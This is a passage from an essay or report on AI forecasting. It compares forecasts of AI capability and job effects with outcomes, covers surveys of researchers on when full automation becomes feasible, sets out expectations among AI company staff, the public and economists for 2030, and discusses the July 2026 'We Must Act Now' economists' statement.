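| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
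| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Nothing large by now (most forecasters) | Nothing large |

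Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd reckons that when they promised a development in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it appeared in 2025, has proved one of the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described, and its revenue figures were too low.

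The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. It had settled five forecasts by August 2026, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code.

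The two records differ mainly because the ledger consists of the most publicised predictions, which tend to be bold and to come from company leaders. Some of the predictions it counts as misses were also only late. In September 2026, nine months after Amodei's forecast missed its deadline, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, though that is one company and Amodei was talking about code in general. A reader who had dismissed the forecast at the deadline would have been unprepared for this change.

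Over the past 18 months, the surveys' forecasts of AI capability have broadly been too slow, and executives' warnings of job losses too fast. Because these came from different forecasters, they don't show that forecasts of capability generally run slow and forecasts of job loss fast. The executives' forecasts of capability were also too fast, and Simon's were too fast by decades.

Todd and the forecasters he scores are a fairer test, because many of them predicted both what AI would be able to do and how it would affect employment. They underestimated AI's abilities but correctly expected no large effect on jobs. So AI at a given level of ability seems to have affected jobs no more than they assumed, and perhaps less. The test is loose, since "no large effect" covers everything from no effect to a 19% gap among young workers in some occupations. It also covers a short period. If firms need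 ten years to reorganise, forecasts of job loss could look too fast for most of that time and then turn out to be right.

### When researchers expect machines to do all work

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the longest-running survey on the question. In it, people who have published at leading AI conferences say what they expect to happen and when. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round, in 2024.

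The survey asks about full automation in two versions, assigned at random. Respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to carry out either every *task* or every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as an example of how strongly wording affects expert survey results.

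The gap makes little sense as a prediction. Katja Grace, who leads the project, meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation could count as one complicated task, according to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. But respondents may have pictured tasks as small, well-defined pieces of work and occupations as whole jobs, with all the unexpected problems that Garicano, Li and Wu describe.

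Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers to both questions with equal weight. On that basis, the median researcher gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of respondents put the chance for 2048 between 1% and 60%, so a single date leaves out most of what the survey found. Barnett's one-in-three chance of below-subsistence wages within 20 years implies a faster timetable than the median researcher's. Jones and Tonetti's simulated explosion shortly before 2060 falls within the median researcher's range of 2048 to 2103.

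Respondents have also been forecasting earlier dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. The mathematics forecast in Todd's comparison comes from the 2024 round, and within two years it proved almost three decades too late. That is a good reason to distrust the researchers' late dates for intellectual work, but a weaker reason to expect robot nurses soon, because a mathematical proof requires no physical work and is much easier to check than a night of nursing care.

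All these dates are for when automation becomes feasible. Survey respondents are told to ignore adoption and to leave out any part of a job in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. So even if 2047 is correct, we would still not know when people would lose their work.

### What insiders, the public and economists expect by 2030

Shorter-term forecasts deal more directly with actual use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports the views of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when they answered. That would be rapid growth, but more than four-fifths of working hours would still not involve AI.

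People who build AI expect much faster change than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. Similarly, 91% of the staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public.

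Part of the difference probably comes from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff say it cuts the time a well-suited task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans. Many Anthropic employees write software, which AI does unusually well, and all of them work for a company that gains if others share their expectations.

Among both the staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how that capability would affect jobs.

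The typical American also expects AI to change the economy. In the survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median answers matched a scenario in which AI makes GDP 8% higher by 2030 and reduces employment in cognitive occupations by 4%.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment. When The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, and even if the number of jobs stayed the same, millions of people could lose one job and find a worse one.

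### The "We Must Act Now" statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a statement on preparing for AI's economic effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Within weeks it had close to 1,800 endorsements (Forbes, 2026).

The four-sentence statement warns that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities, as quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI, and to build incentives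 and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

The signatories disagree about much else. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Acemoglu, who has long worried about automation that replaces workers without saving much, wants to redirect AI so that it benefits workers. Korinek stresses speed, arguing that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

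Lichtenberg (2026) read the statement as an admission that economists are "flying blind", and Cunningham himself compared the situation to driving in fog. An obvious weakness is that almost anyone could sign it, because it describes what "may" and "could" happen, gives no probabilities and proposes no particular law, tax or programme. The signatures show that many prominent economists think a rapid transformation is likely enough to prepare for, but not that they expect one.

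Some signatories also have a commercial interest in AI. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* lists OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among the signatories, and Korinek is on leave at Anthropic. A warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful also advertises AI, but it could still be true, and most signatories work at universities and research organisations.

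How to prepare depends on which of Restrepo's paths the economy takes. If compute is the limit, pay changes gradually, so governments could watch the data and expand retraining as people left the tasks that machines were taking over. If software is the limit, a skill can lose much of its value almost at once, so wage insurance would help only if it was in place before wages fell.
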